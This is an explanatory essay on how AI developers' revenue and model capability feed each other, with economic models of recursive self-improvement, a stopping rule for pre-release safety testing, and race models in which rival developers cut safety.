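# How AI capability and AI revenue drive each other, and what that does to testing before release

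## How a deployed model earns money and where the money goes

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build large AI models and sell access to them. They spend much of their revenue on building the next model, along with money from investors who expect much larger earnings later. If the next model is more capable and therefore sells better, the company has more money to build the one after that, which creates an economic feedback loop between capability and revenue.

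Before selling a model, the company also has to find out whether it is dangerous. That takes time, and the model earns nothing from customers until it is on sale. The loop between capability and revenue might therefore leave less time for testing, though the effect might be small or absent. The loop itself might also be weaker than companies suggest to investors.

Capability means how well a model performs tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, or by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given time, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing if a rival releases a better one.

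### From training to replacement

A developer starts spending well before it has a model. It needs compute, or computing power, which covers chips, data centres and electricity. It has to book much of this years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, The Indian Express' account of the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

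Compute has three uses. Training compute builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of text and other data. Experimental compute runs the research trials that tell a company what to train and how, most of which never turn into a product. Inference compute runs the finished model every time somebody uses it. Largely the same chips can do all three. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* points out that Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides it. Because the pool is shared, an hour of chip time used for one purpose is unavailable for the others.

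Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion, or about 27%, went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The outlet inferred this figure from the accounts, and it combines training compute with experimental compute and some inference.

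Before a developer releases a model, staff and outside testers check it for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. This testing uses people and inference compute. Anthropic told investors that its customers already want more compute than it has, so test runs presumably compete with paying work. The larger expense is probably the cost of delay, which is the profit and market position a developer loses for each day it postpones a release.

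A day's delay in releasing a new model costs the developer the profit that model would have added, plus any business a rival wins in the meantime. The developer's total daily sales can overstate this cost, because its existing models keep selling while the new one waits. At the pace of sales that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives for the end of October 2026, Anthropic was taking in roughly $220 million a day, all of it from models already on sale. The cost of a day's delay could be very little or a great deal, depending on how far ahead the rival is.

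A model starts earning money when it is released. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly fee. Token payments are consumption-based revenue, which rises and falls with use, and monthly fees are subscription revenue, which stays the same however much the subscriber uses the model. OpenAI also sells advertising in the free version of ChatGPT.

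Prices per token are low. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes a round of price cuts, after which the company charged $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million tokens written for its model GPT-5.6 Terra. A job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and writes 10,000 therefore costs the customer 32 cents. The same job costs about 3 cents on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. At these prices, revenue comes from volume, above all from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves and use tokens at every step.

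Whether a better model brings in more revenue per customer depends partly on how it is priced. Under a subscription, heavier use only raises the seller's costs, unless it persuades people to stay or move to a more expensive plan. Under consumption-based pricing, heavier use raises revenue, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects customers to use more agents for more steps. But a better model may finish the job in fewer tokens, and competition or cheaper serving may lower the price. OpenAI recently cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. Total revenue grows only if customers spend more on new work than they save on existing work.

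In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. About another 19 cents went to marketing and to fees for partners, chiefly the cloud companies that resell Claude. Research, development and overheads took slightly more than the remaining 66 cents, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. Revenue from models already on sale comfortably covered the cost of selling and serving them, but the cost of developing their successors pushed the company into loss.

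Developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports, about two months after Fable 5.1. The older model can stay on sale for a while, usually to customers who have built something around it, but it has only a short time to earn money as the best model on offer. The contracts for computing capacity last far longer. Anthropic's agreement with Google for chips runs to July 2033 and its agreement with Amazon to April 2036, and both require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

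Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's compute obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. This mismatch is one reason to expect commercial pressure on release dates. A company with fixed costs is less able to wait out a bad quarter than one with flexible costs. It needs customers to keep buying, and a new model is the main thing it has to offer them.

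### Two ways to count revenue

Reports about AI companies switch between two measures of revenue that can differ by half or more. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a stated period under accounting rules. Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as last month's sales times twelve. No accounting standard defines run rate, and each company chooses how to calculate it.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion in January and grows by 10 per cent every month. In December it earns about $2.85 billion, so it can announce a run rate of $34 billion, while its booked revenue for the year is $21 billion. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them comes entirely from growth. Faster growth makes the gap wider.

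A company's annualized revenue, or run rate, can be much higher than its booked revenue. OpenAI gave its annualized revenue for 2025 as more than $20 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's booked revenue for that year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on a leaked financial statement, not a public filing. Anthropic had a run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and had booked $33.24 billion in the nine months up to that date, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. It is a mistake to compare one company's run rate with another's booked revenue, or to divide a run rate by a year's costs.

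A run rate is also based on the assumption that last month's revenue will repeat. That is fairly safe for subscriptions, but customers who pay by use can cut back without cancelling anything. Anthropic told investors that this consumption-based revenue would remain the "substantial majority" of its total, according to Financial Express. The Morningstar analyst's description of such revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual seems about right.

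### Four routes from one model to the next

Most directly, revenue pays for compute and staff. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), describes a cycle in which compute improves models, better models attract users, and the resulting revenue pays for more compute. This money is available only after customers have paid.

Expected revenue attracts investment that can arrive years before the revenue does, and in larger sums than customers have paid so far. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale of shares to business partners brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is more than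 three times the revenue the company had booked in the first nine months of the year. The partners included Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, all of which sell Anthropic computing power or the hardware behind it, so some of their investment will presumably return to them as payment.

By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts its cash and short-term investments on that date at $131.7 billion. Because the company still held nearly as much as it had raised, the fundraising total doesn't show that investors paid for the models now on sale. Investors' money can still shape development before the company spends it, because a balance that large probably persuades suppliers to sign contracts. Anthropic's commitments, almost all for compute, came to about $900.9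 billion by November, and few suppliers would accept such promises from a company with no cash.

In the usage-data loop, a company trains or selects later versions of a model using ratings and behaviour from people who use the deployed product. When a user clicks a thumbs-up, or abandons one answer and accepts another, the developer learns something it could not easily have bought. OpenAI states that feedback from products helps shape its research, which is a weaker claim than saying it trains on the feedback, although developers do train models on user ratings. Users don't have to pay to provide this data, which is part of the case for offering a free version. A developer can spend money from the other routes on whatever improvements it chooses, but training on ratings pushes a model towards whatever users reward.

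A model can also speed up the company's own research, even without customers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20 per cent. According to Financial Express, Anthropic reported in its amended prospectus that Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and a share of code doesn't measure research speed. If the people who used to write the code now spend their time checking it, the gain could be much smaller than 90 per cent suggests.

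Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. A developer that holds a model back from sale gives up revenue and customer feedback, but it can still use the model to help develop the next one. It therefore loses less by waiting than it appears to from outside, which should make waiting easier. But checks that a company completes only before a sale may come after months of internal use, and a model that is never sold might not undergo them at all.

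### Three links, and why a correlation settles none of them

The loop works as its builders describe only if more capable models bring in more revenue than less capable ones would have, and that revenue leads to development that would not otherwise have happened. Commercial pressure affects testing if developers with more to gain from an early release give less time or care to the checks before it.

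That last link is suspect because the developer bears the whole cost of delay, while much of what testing prevents is external harm, meaning damage that falls on other people and is not charged to the developer. A company's reputation, its fear of lawsuits and the convictions of the people who run it are reasons to test anyway. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, though that duty does not specify how many weeks a test should last. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising on the day the shares began trading to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" for confidence in their safety, but a pledge is not evidence of what a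 company will do when a rival is a month ahead.

Friar notes that OpenAI's compute and its annualized revenue both grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, and concludes that revenue tracks compute. That may be true, but three yearly figures for each are weak evidence. Any two quantities that triple every year will correlate almost perfectly, whatever connects them. More compute may have raised revenue by making the models better. It may instead have let OpenAI serve more people with models that were already good enough, in which case better models contributed little to the growth. Or investors' money may have driven both, by paying for the chips and for the free service that attracted customers.

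It is hard to tell how much capability drives revenue. Both have risen since 2023, but so have the number of businesses that know how to use a model, the size of the sales teams, and the number of cloud services that carry the product. Clearer evidence would be customers switching when one model overtakes another and little else changes. It is also hard to tell how much revenue drives development, because the order of events can mislead. Companies book compute years ahead based on revenue forecasts, so they can spend the money before the revenue that justifies it arrives, and the forecasts can be wrong.

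It is even harder to tell how revenue affects testing. If testing periods shrank while revenue grew, commercial pressure could be the cause, but so could better tools that make testing faster. An unchanged testing period wouldn't prove that testing was adequate either, since a more capable model may need more checking than the last one did. Isolating the effect of revenue would require knowing how long the same company would have tested the same model with less money at stake, which nobody can observe directly.

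Economic models show what follows from their assumptions. Accounts and market data record sums but not their causes. Experiments can isolate a cause, but in a setting much smaller than a market. Records and testimony are close to the real decisions, but they are selected, often by people with a stake in them. Considering each kind of evidence separately keeps these weaknesses in view and makes it harder to count the same company's claim twice when it appears in two places.

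## Economic models of the loop from capability to revenue to computing power

An economic model can show how strongly revenue would have to depend on capability for AI progress to speed up by itself, but it can't establish how strong that dependence is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of loop. In the first, AI systems help with AI research. The second, the economic feedback loop, runs through revenue. They have worked out how strong the two loops would have to be together for this speed-up to happen, but so far they have put real numbers only on the first.

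### When growth speeds up by itself

The economic model is built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with everything else held constant. If 1 per cent more training compute makes an AI model 0.5 per cent more capable, the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is 0.5.

The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so one weak step can make the whole loop weak. Suppose 1 per cent better algorithms raise capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.8 per cent. Then 1 per cent better algorithms speed up further improvement by 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 per cent.

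Growth speeds up if the loop's strength is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and adds 10 a year, a growth rate of 10 per cent. When it reaches 200 units, it has to add 20 a year to keep growing at that rate. If the larger stock lets it add 25, growth rises to 12.5 per cent. If it can add only 15, growth falls to 7.5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call rising growth a self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up without any increase in inputs from outside the loop, such as more human researchers.

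In the standard model of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, existing knowledge can make new discoveries easier or harder. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that it doesn't make them nearly easy enough to keep progress steady without ever more researchers. AI might be different because the product can do some of the research and also earn money to fund more of it.

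World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the condition for explosive growth as every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returning more than a dollar of output. This requires more than ordinary profit, because a company can earn two dollars for each dollar it spends, year after year, and never grow any faster. Growth accelerates if the company's additions to computing power and knowledge grow by a larger percentage than the stocks they add to.

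### The three loops and their sum

Cunningham and colleagues use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency: doubling it halves the training compute needed for a given capability |
| Ȧ | The rate at which research adds to A |
| C | Capability |
| Y | Economic output, which can be a country's GDP or one company's revenue |
| T | Training compute |
| D | Data |
| E | Experimental compute |
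| K | Inference compute used for research |
| ε(Y, C) | The elasticity of Y to C, and likewise for any other pair |

Growth accelerates by itself when three terms add up to more than 1.

In the core research loop, more capable models speed up algorithmic research, and better algorithms make the next models more capable. The loop's strength is ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)], where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which efficiency improves, and ε(x, y) is the percentage change in x when y rises by 1 per cent. The divisor accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If ε(Ȧ, A) is −1, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency slows further improvement by 1 per cent. The divisor is then 2, so the loop is half as strong as it would be if past gains had no effect on the pace of new ones.

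The indirect economic loop is ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]. Capability raises revenue, and revenue pays for training compute and data, which make the next model more capable even without new discoveries. The formula has no division because the loop doesn't go through algorithmic research.

The direct economic loop is ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)]. Here revenue buys compute for experiments and for AI systems that do research, so it has to produce better algorithms before it produces a better model.

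The mathematics behind the sum comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models economies where research in one sector helps research in others. In these models, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The simulation starts from that automation, so it can't show whether or when companies will achieve it. Basil Halperin is an author of both papers, so their agreement on the theory is not independent confirmation.

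### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how the condition works. The elasticity of algorithmic improvement is −1 with respect to algorithmic efficiency, 0.8 with respect to capability, and 0.8 with respect to experimental and inference compute combined. The elasticity of capability is 0.5 with respect to efficiency, 0.5 with respect to training compute, and 0.2 with respect to data. For the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, the table uses two values, 0.6 and 1.1.

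| Loop | Calculation | Revenue elasticity 0.6 | Revenue elasticity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core research | 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Indirect economic | revenue elasticity × (0.5 + 0.2) | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Direct economic | revenue elasticity × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Sum | | 0.74 | 1.19 |

Both columns assume the same technology and differ only in how much more customers spend when the models improve. This difference determines whether growth accelerates. With these numbers, the sum crosses 1 at a revenue elasticity of about 0.89.

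Revenue can drive much of the progress in capability even when the sum is below 1. This example keeps the invented numbers and assumes that hiring researchers adds 10 per cent a year to the rate of algorithmic improvement. If revenue didn't respond to capability at all, capability would settle into growth of about 3 per cent a year. With a revenue elasticity of 0.6, the sum would be 0.74 and growth would settle at nearly 10 per cent. Most of the progress would then depend on revenue, although growth wouldn't accelerate by itself.

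So revenue can pay for development that wouldn't otherwise happen without meeting the much stricter condition for acceleration. Evidence that growth isn't accelerating wouldn't count against the claim that revenue pays for such development.

### Training once and running many copies

More computing power can raise a company's revenue by making its models more capable and by letting it serve more customers with the model it already has. The condition includes only the first effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, included both in an earlier argument about increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

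A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Doubling the inference compute doubles the number of copies and the output. Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. A model with more training often needs less computation to do the same job, while a model with less training can sometimes catch up by producing many answers and picking the best.

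Together these make output proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c measures how much inference a developer saves by training more. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In its example, a developer starts with equal amounts of training and inference compute and doubles both. It can run twice as many copies, and each unit of inference compute yields twice as much, so doubling total compute quadruples output. If c were 0.5, output would be about 2.8 times as high.

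Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them to make more. Each doubling of the chips also doubles training compute, which makes the chips not used for training more productive, so growth accelerates. In this economy, chips never wear out, nobody consumes anything, and there are no customers whose demand could limit growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trade between training and inference usually holds over a few orders of magnitude, after which more of one no longer makes up for less of the other. The increasing returns would therefore stop after some number of doublings.

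The bigger problem for a company is that more output doesn't necessarily bring more revenue. Epoch AI holds prices constant to keep the argument simple, but if a company produces four times as much and the price falls by three quarters, its revenue stays the same. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, so it has to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue from that model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) is more optimistic. It finds that greater efficiency leads customers to use so much more AI that total compute use and industry revenue both rise, but this result follows from how the paper models demand. The condition of Cunningham and colleagues leaves open whether revenue rises, because a fall in prices would show up as a lower revenue elasticity.

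### Money, chips and rivals

Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company adds inputs in proportion to its output, so if revenue rises by 1 per cent, it adds training compute, data, experimental compute and research inference 1 per cent faster. This resembles the standard assumption in models of whole economies that people save and invest a steady share of national income, but it is much less plausible for a single AI company.

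Investors are the main reason AI companies' spending may not rise in line with their revenue. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that these companies' budgets come largely from investors' expectations, not current revenue. Sums as large as Anthropic raised in November 2026 can make spending respond more or less strongly to revenue than assumed. If investors treat each jump in capability as a sign of much larger profits later, spending rises by more than revenue. If they have already committed the money, spending may hardly respond to revenue.

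The response of spending to revenue matters as much as the revenue elasticity, because the two are multiplied together. In the invented example with a revenue elasticity of 1.1, the sum falls from 1.19 to 0.89 and the acceleration disappears if spending on inputs rises by only 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in revenue. With the lower revenue elasticity of 0.6, a spending response of 1.5 per cent would lift the sum from 0.74 to 1.01, so investors willing to fund the extra spending could start an acceleration that revenue from customers would not support alone.

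Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting round this by letting Y stand for a company's whole budget, from customers and investors together. That makes the model more realistic, but it no longer describes revenue alone. The elasticity of budget to capability could be high because customers are buying or because investors are excited, and only the first would show that better models pay for themselves.

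In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, spending on compute can exceed 10 per cent of world output before AI has produced much value. That is roughly 50 times the level when Epoch AI published the simulation. In the full *GATE* (2025) paper, a single benevolent planner makes every decision and, in the basic version, can see the future, so nobody has to persuade a lender. Epoch AI warns against reading the results as forecasts, and notes that with the default settings the planner immediately devotes 20 per cent of world output to AI. The order of events still seems useful, with expectations first and revenue later. An optional version with uncertain investors produces more moderate spending.

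In practice, investors can fund computing power ahead of revenue for some years, but probably not indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut their investments if these don't generate revenue, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute behind recent advances. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that computing power can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost.

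A company with enough money may still be unable to get the chips it wants. When Y is one company's revenue, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the company can buy more without much affecting prices. That is reasonable for a small buyer, but it can't hold for all the frontier developers at once, because they draw on the same chip factories and electricity grids. The paper cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If developers' combined budgets outgrow supply, some of the extra money will go into higher prices. Local opposition also limits supply, with at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited in the paper.

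The revenue elasticity also depends on what rivals do. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a model's profitability depends on its lead over competing models, so one company's investment reduces the value of what the others have already built. A developer that improves its model by 10 per cent might gain many customers if its rivals' models stay the same, but it may gain none from those rivals if they also improve by 10 per cent. The elasticity could therefore be far higher for one company acting alone than for the industry, and using the single-company figure in a model of the whole economy would exaggerate the strength of the loop.

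### What the calibration covers

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself, but only for the core research loop. They divided that loop into three factors that multiply together.

The first is the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with the effort that goes into it. They estimate that both roughly triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. The third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. (This can't be compared with the 0.5 in the invented example, because its size depends on the scale chosen for capability.) They have almost no evidence for the second, the response of research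 effort to capability, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the three to multiply to more than 1. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The paper roughly estimates the actual figure from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, AI gave engineers little clear benefit. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers speed up only part of research, so the true value may be lower.

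The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and the authors believe the response has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the response would be 19 per cent a point. The threshold would also fall to about 7 per cent if algorithmic efficiency were growing tenfold a year, another estimate in the paper, rather than threefold. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes, each unit of it achieves less and the threshold is higher.

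Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. That level of confidence seems right. The 15 and 9 per cent figures are useful mainly for helping researchers decide what to measure.

The calibration also leaves out revenue. Cunningham and colleagues chose the research loop partly for simplicity and partly because "larger economic feedback loops will be slower". They are surely right about the speed, since a company can change its software in a day but needs much longer to build a data centre. But a slow loop can still be strong, and the condition does not include delays. At 9 per cent a point, the core research loop has a strength of roughly 0.6, so the two economic loops need to supply only about 0.4 more for the sum to pass 1. In the invented example,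 they supply 0.54 even with the lower revenue elasticity.

Nobody yet knows whether they do. The full condition depends on five more elasticities, and the paper leaves estimating it to future work. Published accounts provide some evidence for single companies, but there is little evidence for whole economies. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

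The research loop may need money anyway. AI systems that write more code still need compute for experiments to find out which ideas work. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can substitute for compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements also pay off only in very large training runs. The paper gives an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually have no effect until the developer has more training compute. The closer reality is to that case, the more the research loop depends on money from customers and investors.

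### Narrow and broad capabilities

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single quantity, so that whatever makes an AI system better at AI research also makes it worth more to a hospital or a law firm. In another version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, while the economic loops depend on broad ones.

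AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the answer, as it can when a program has to run faster. A developer might therefore see its research speed up while its models improve only slowly at work that depends on judgement. It would report excellent progress on benchmarks, but its revenue would lag behind. Research progress and revenue are never completely separate, though, because coding helps with AI research and customers also pay for it.

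A narrow acceleration could also stall. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need no compute at all, the total falls by only half, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI research speeds up for a while and then slows because of the parts AI can't yet improve.

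Cunningham and colleagues observe that if computing power remains important, even minor friction in deploying models will slow revenue growth and further scaling. Testing before a sale is one such friction, though the developer can still deploy the model internally during the tests. In the invented example with a sum of 0.74, a developer that never sold its models would lose the two economic loops, which contribute 0.54, and keep the research loop, which contributes 0.20. A developer that tested for a few more weeks would keep all three loops but receive its revenue later.

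## Economic models of when a developer stops testing and releases

Testing delays revenue, so a firm that wants to make money eventually decides it has tested enough. Economists find that point by comparing what each extra day of testing would save the firm with what it would cost. The firm keeps testing as long as the saving is larger.

### The stopping rule

Let p(t) be the chance that a model still has an undiscovered serious fault after t days of testing, L the loss if customers get a model with that fault, and c the cost of each day of delay. A firm that tests for t days expects to lose p(t) × L to the fault and c × t to the delay. The firm minimizes the total by testing until the daily reduction in p(t) × L shrinks to c. If the reduction is less than c from the start, the firm releases at once.

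In an invented example, the chance of a fault after t days of testing is p(t) = 0.10·e^(−t/20). It starts at 10 per cent and falls each day by about a twentieth of what remains. The daily reduction shrinks because tests find the easy faults first. The fault would cost the firm $5 billion and everyone, including the firm, $50 billion. At the start, each day of testing removes about half a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25 million to the firm and $250 million to everyone. The best stopping time is 20 × ln(0.005 × L ÷ c) days, or zero if that is negative, where L is the loss from the fault and c is the cost of another day of testing.

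| Cost of delay per day | Losses counted | Days of testing | Chance of a fault at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | The firm's | 0 | 10% |
| $30 million | Everyone's | 42 | 1.2% |
| $15 million | The firm's | 10 | 6% |
| $15 million | Everyone's | 56 | 0.6% |

The stopping time depends on the ratio of the developer's potential loss, L, to its cost of delay, c, so growth alone doesn't shorten testing. If both rise tenfold, the developer tests for exactly as long as before. The economic feedback loop shortens testing only if it raises the cost of delay faster than it raises the developer's own potential loss. Either could rise faster, because a company worth $2 trillion also has a lot to lose from a scandal.

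Suppose better tools make tests work twice as fast, so that p(t) is 0.10·e^(−t/10), and each day of delay costs $30 million. The best testing time, counting everyone's losses, falls from 42 days to 28. The firm would have skipped testing with the slower tools, but now tests for 5 days. So a shorter testing period can be better, and better tools may lead a firm to test for longer.

The rule also assumes that the firm knows p(t), which it doesn't, so an overconfident firm can release too early without being greedy. If the firm with a $15 million cost of delay wrongly believes that the initial chance of a fault is 5 per cent, it values testing at $12.5 million a day and releases at once instead of after 10 days.

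### How much of the gap comes from rivals

The $30 million a day that the firm loses by waiting can be split into two equal parts: $15 million that the new model would have earned regardless of competition, and $15 million of business that a rival takes during the delay. For society, the second part is largely a transfer, since the customers still get a model and the rival gets their money, although the rival's model may suit them less well and switching takes effort. The calculation for society should therefore use $15 million a day for delay and $50 billion for harm, which gives 56 days of testing, while the firm does none.

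Removing the rival first raises the firm's testing time from 0 days to 10, and counting external harm then raises it to 56. In the opposite order, counting external harm adds 42 days and removing the rival adds the last 14. In both cases, external harm accounts for at least three quarters of the gap.

That split follows from the invented numbers, in which the fault costs everyone ten times what it costs the firm, while the rival only doubles the cost of delay. Rivalry could matter much more between two companies with nearly identical models.

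Delay also costs society, because customers usually get more out of a model than they pay for it, and they lose that surplus while they wait. If the surplus is another $15 million a day, society's cost of delay is back to $30 million a day and the best testing time is 42 days. Releasing at once would be best for society only if that cost reached $250 million a day.

### A race with one winner

The stopping rule takes the cost of delay as given, but a rival's plans depend on the firm's own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

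A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The team wins with probability 1/n, and its win is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(e × n), so safety falls with more teams or more enmity. If this value exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

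Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With µ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
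| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by neglecting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but further information and additional teams don't always add risk. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that neglected safety.

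In all three cases the teams take the risk, but the most capable team still wins, as it would have if every team had been careful.

The percentages in this race model don't carry over to companies selling AI models in 2026. The race model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety, while real developers release new models every few months and the runner-up still has customers. It also leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. It adds to the stopping rule by showing that rivalry can produce a lot of danger even when only the racers can be hurt.

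### Why waiting together costs less than waiting alone

All the firms in the race would gain if they agreed to full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a simple formula for the expected payoff in the *Racing to the Precipice* model. With n equally placed firms and enmity e, each firm's expected payoff is the expected level of safety multiplied by a number that depends only on n and e. For two firms with enmity 1, that number is one half. If both know everything and µ is 2, safety averages 58 per cent, so each firm expects 0.29. With full safety, each would expect 0.50 and have the same chance of winning as before.

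*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, calls this a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by taking less care. The argument depends on there being a real advantage in going first. The paper acknowledges that there may not be one, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the advantage is small, companies have little to gain by cutting corners to go first.

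Under the stopping rule, a firm that would lose $30 million a day by waiting alone does no testing. If its rival waits too, the firm keeps the $15 million a day of business it would otherwise lose to that rival, and it tests for 10 days even though it still considers only its own interests. This is a good argument for coordinated delay, but 10 days is well short of the 56 days the firm would test if it counted harm to others, and coordination gives it no commercial reason to count that harm.

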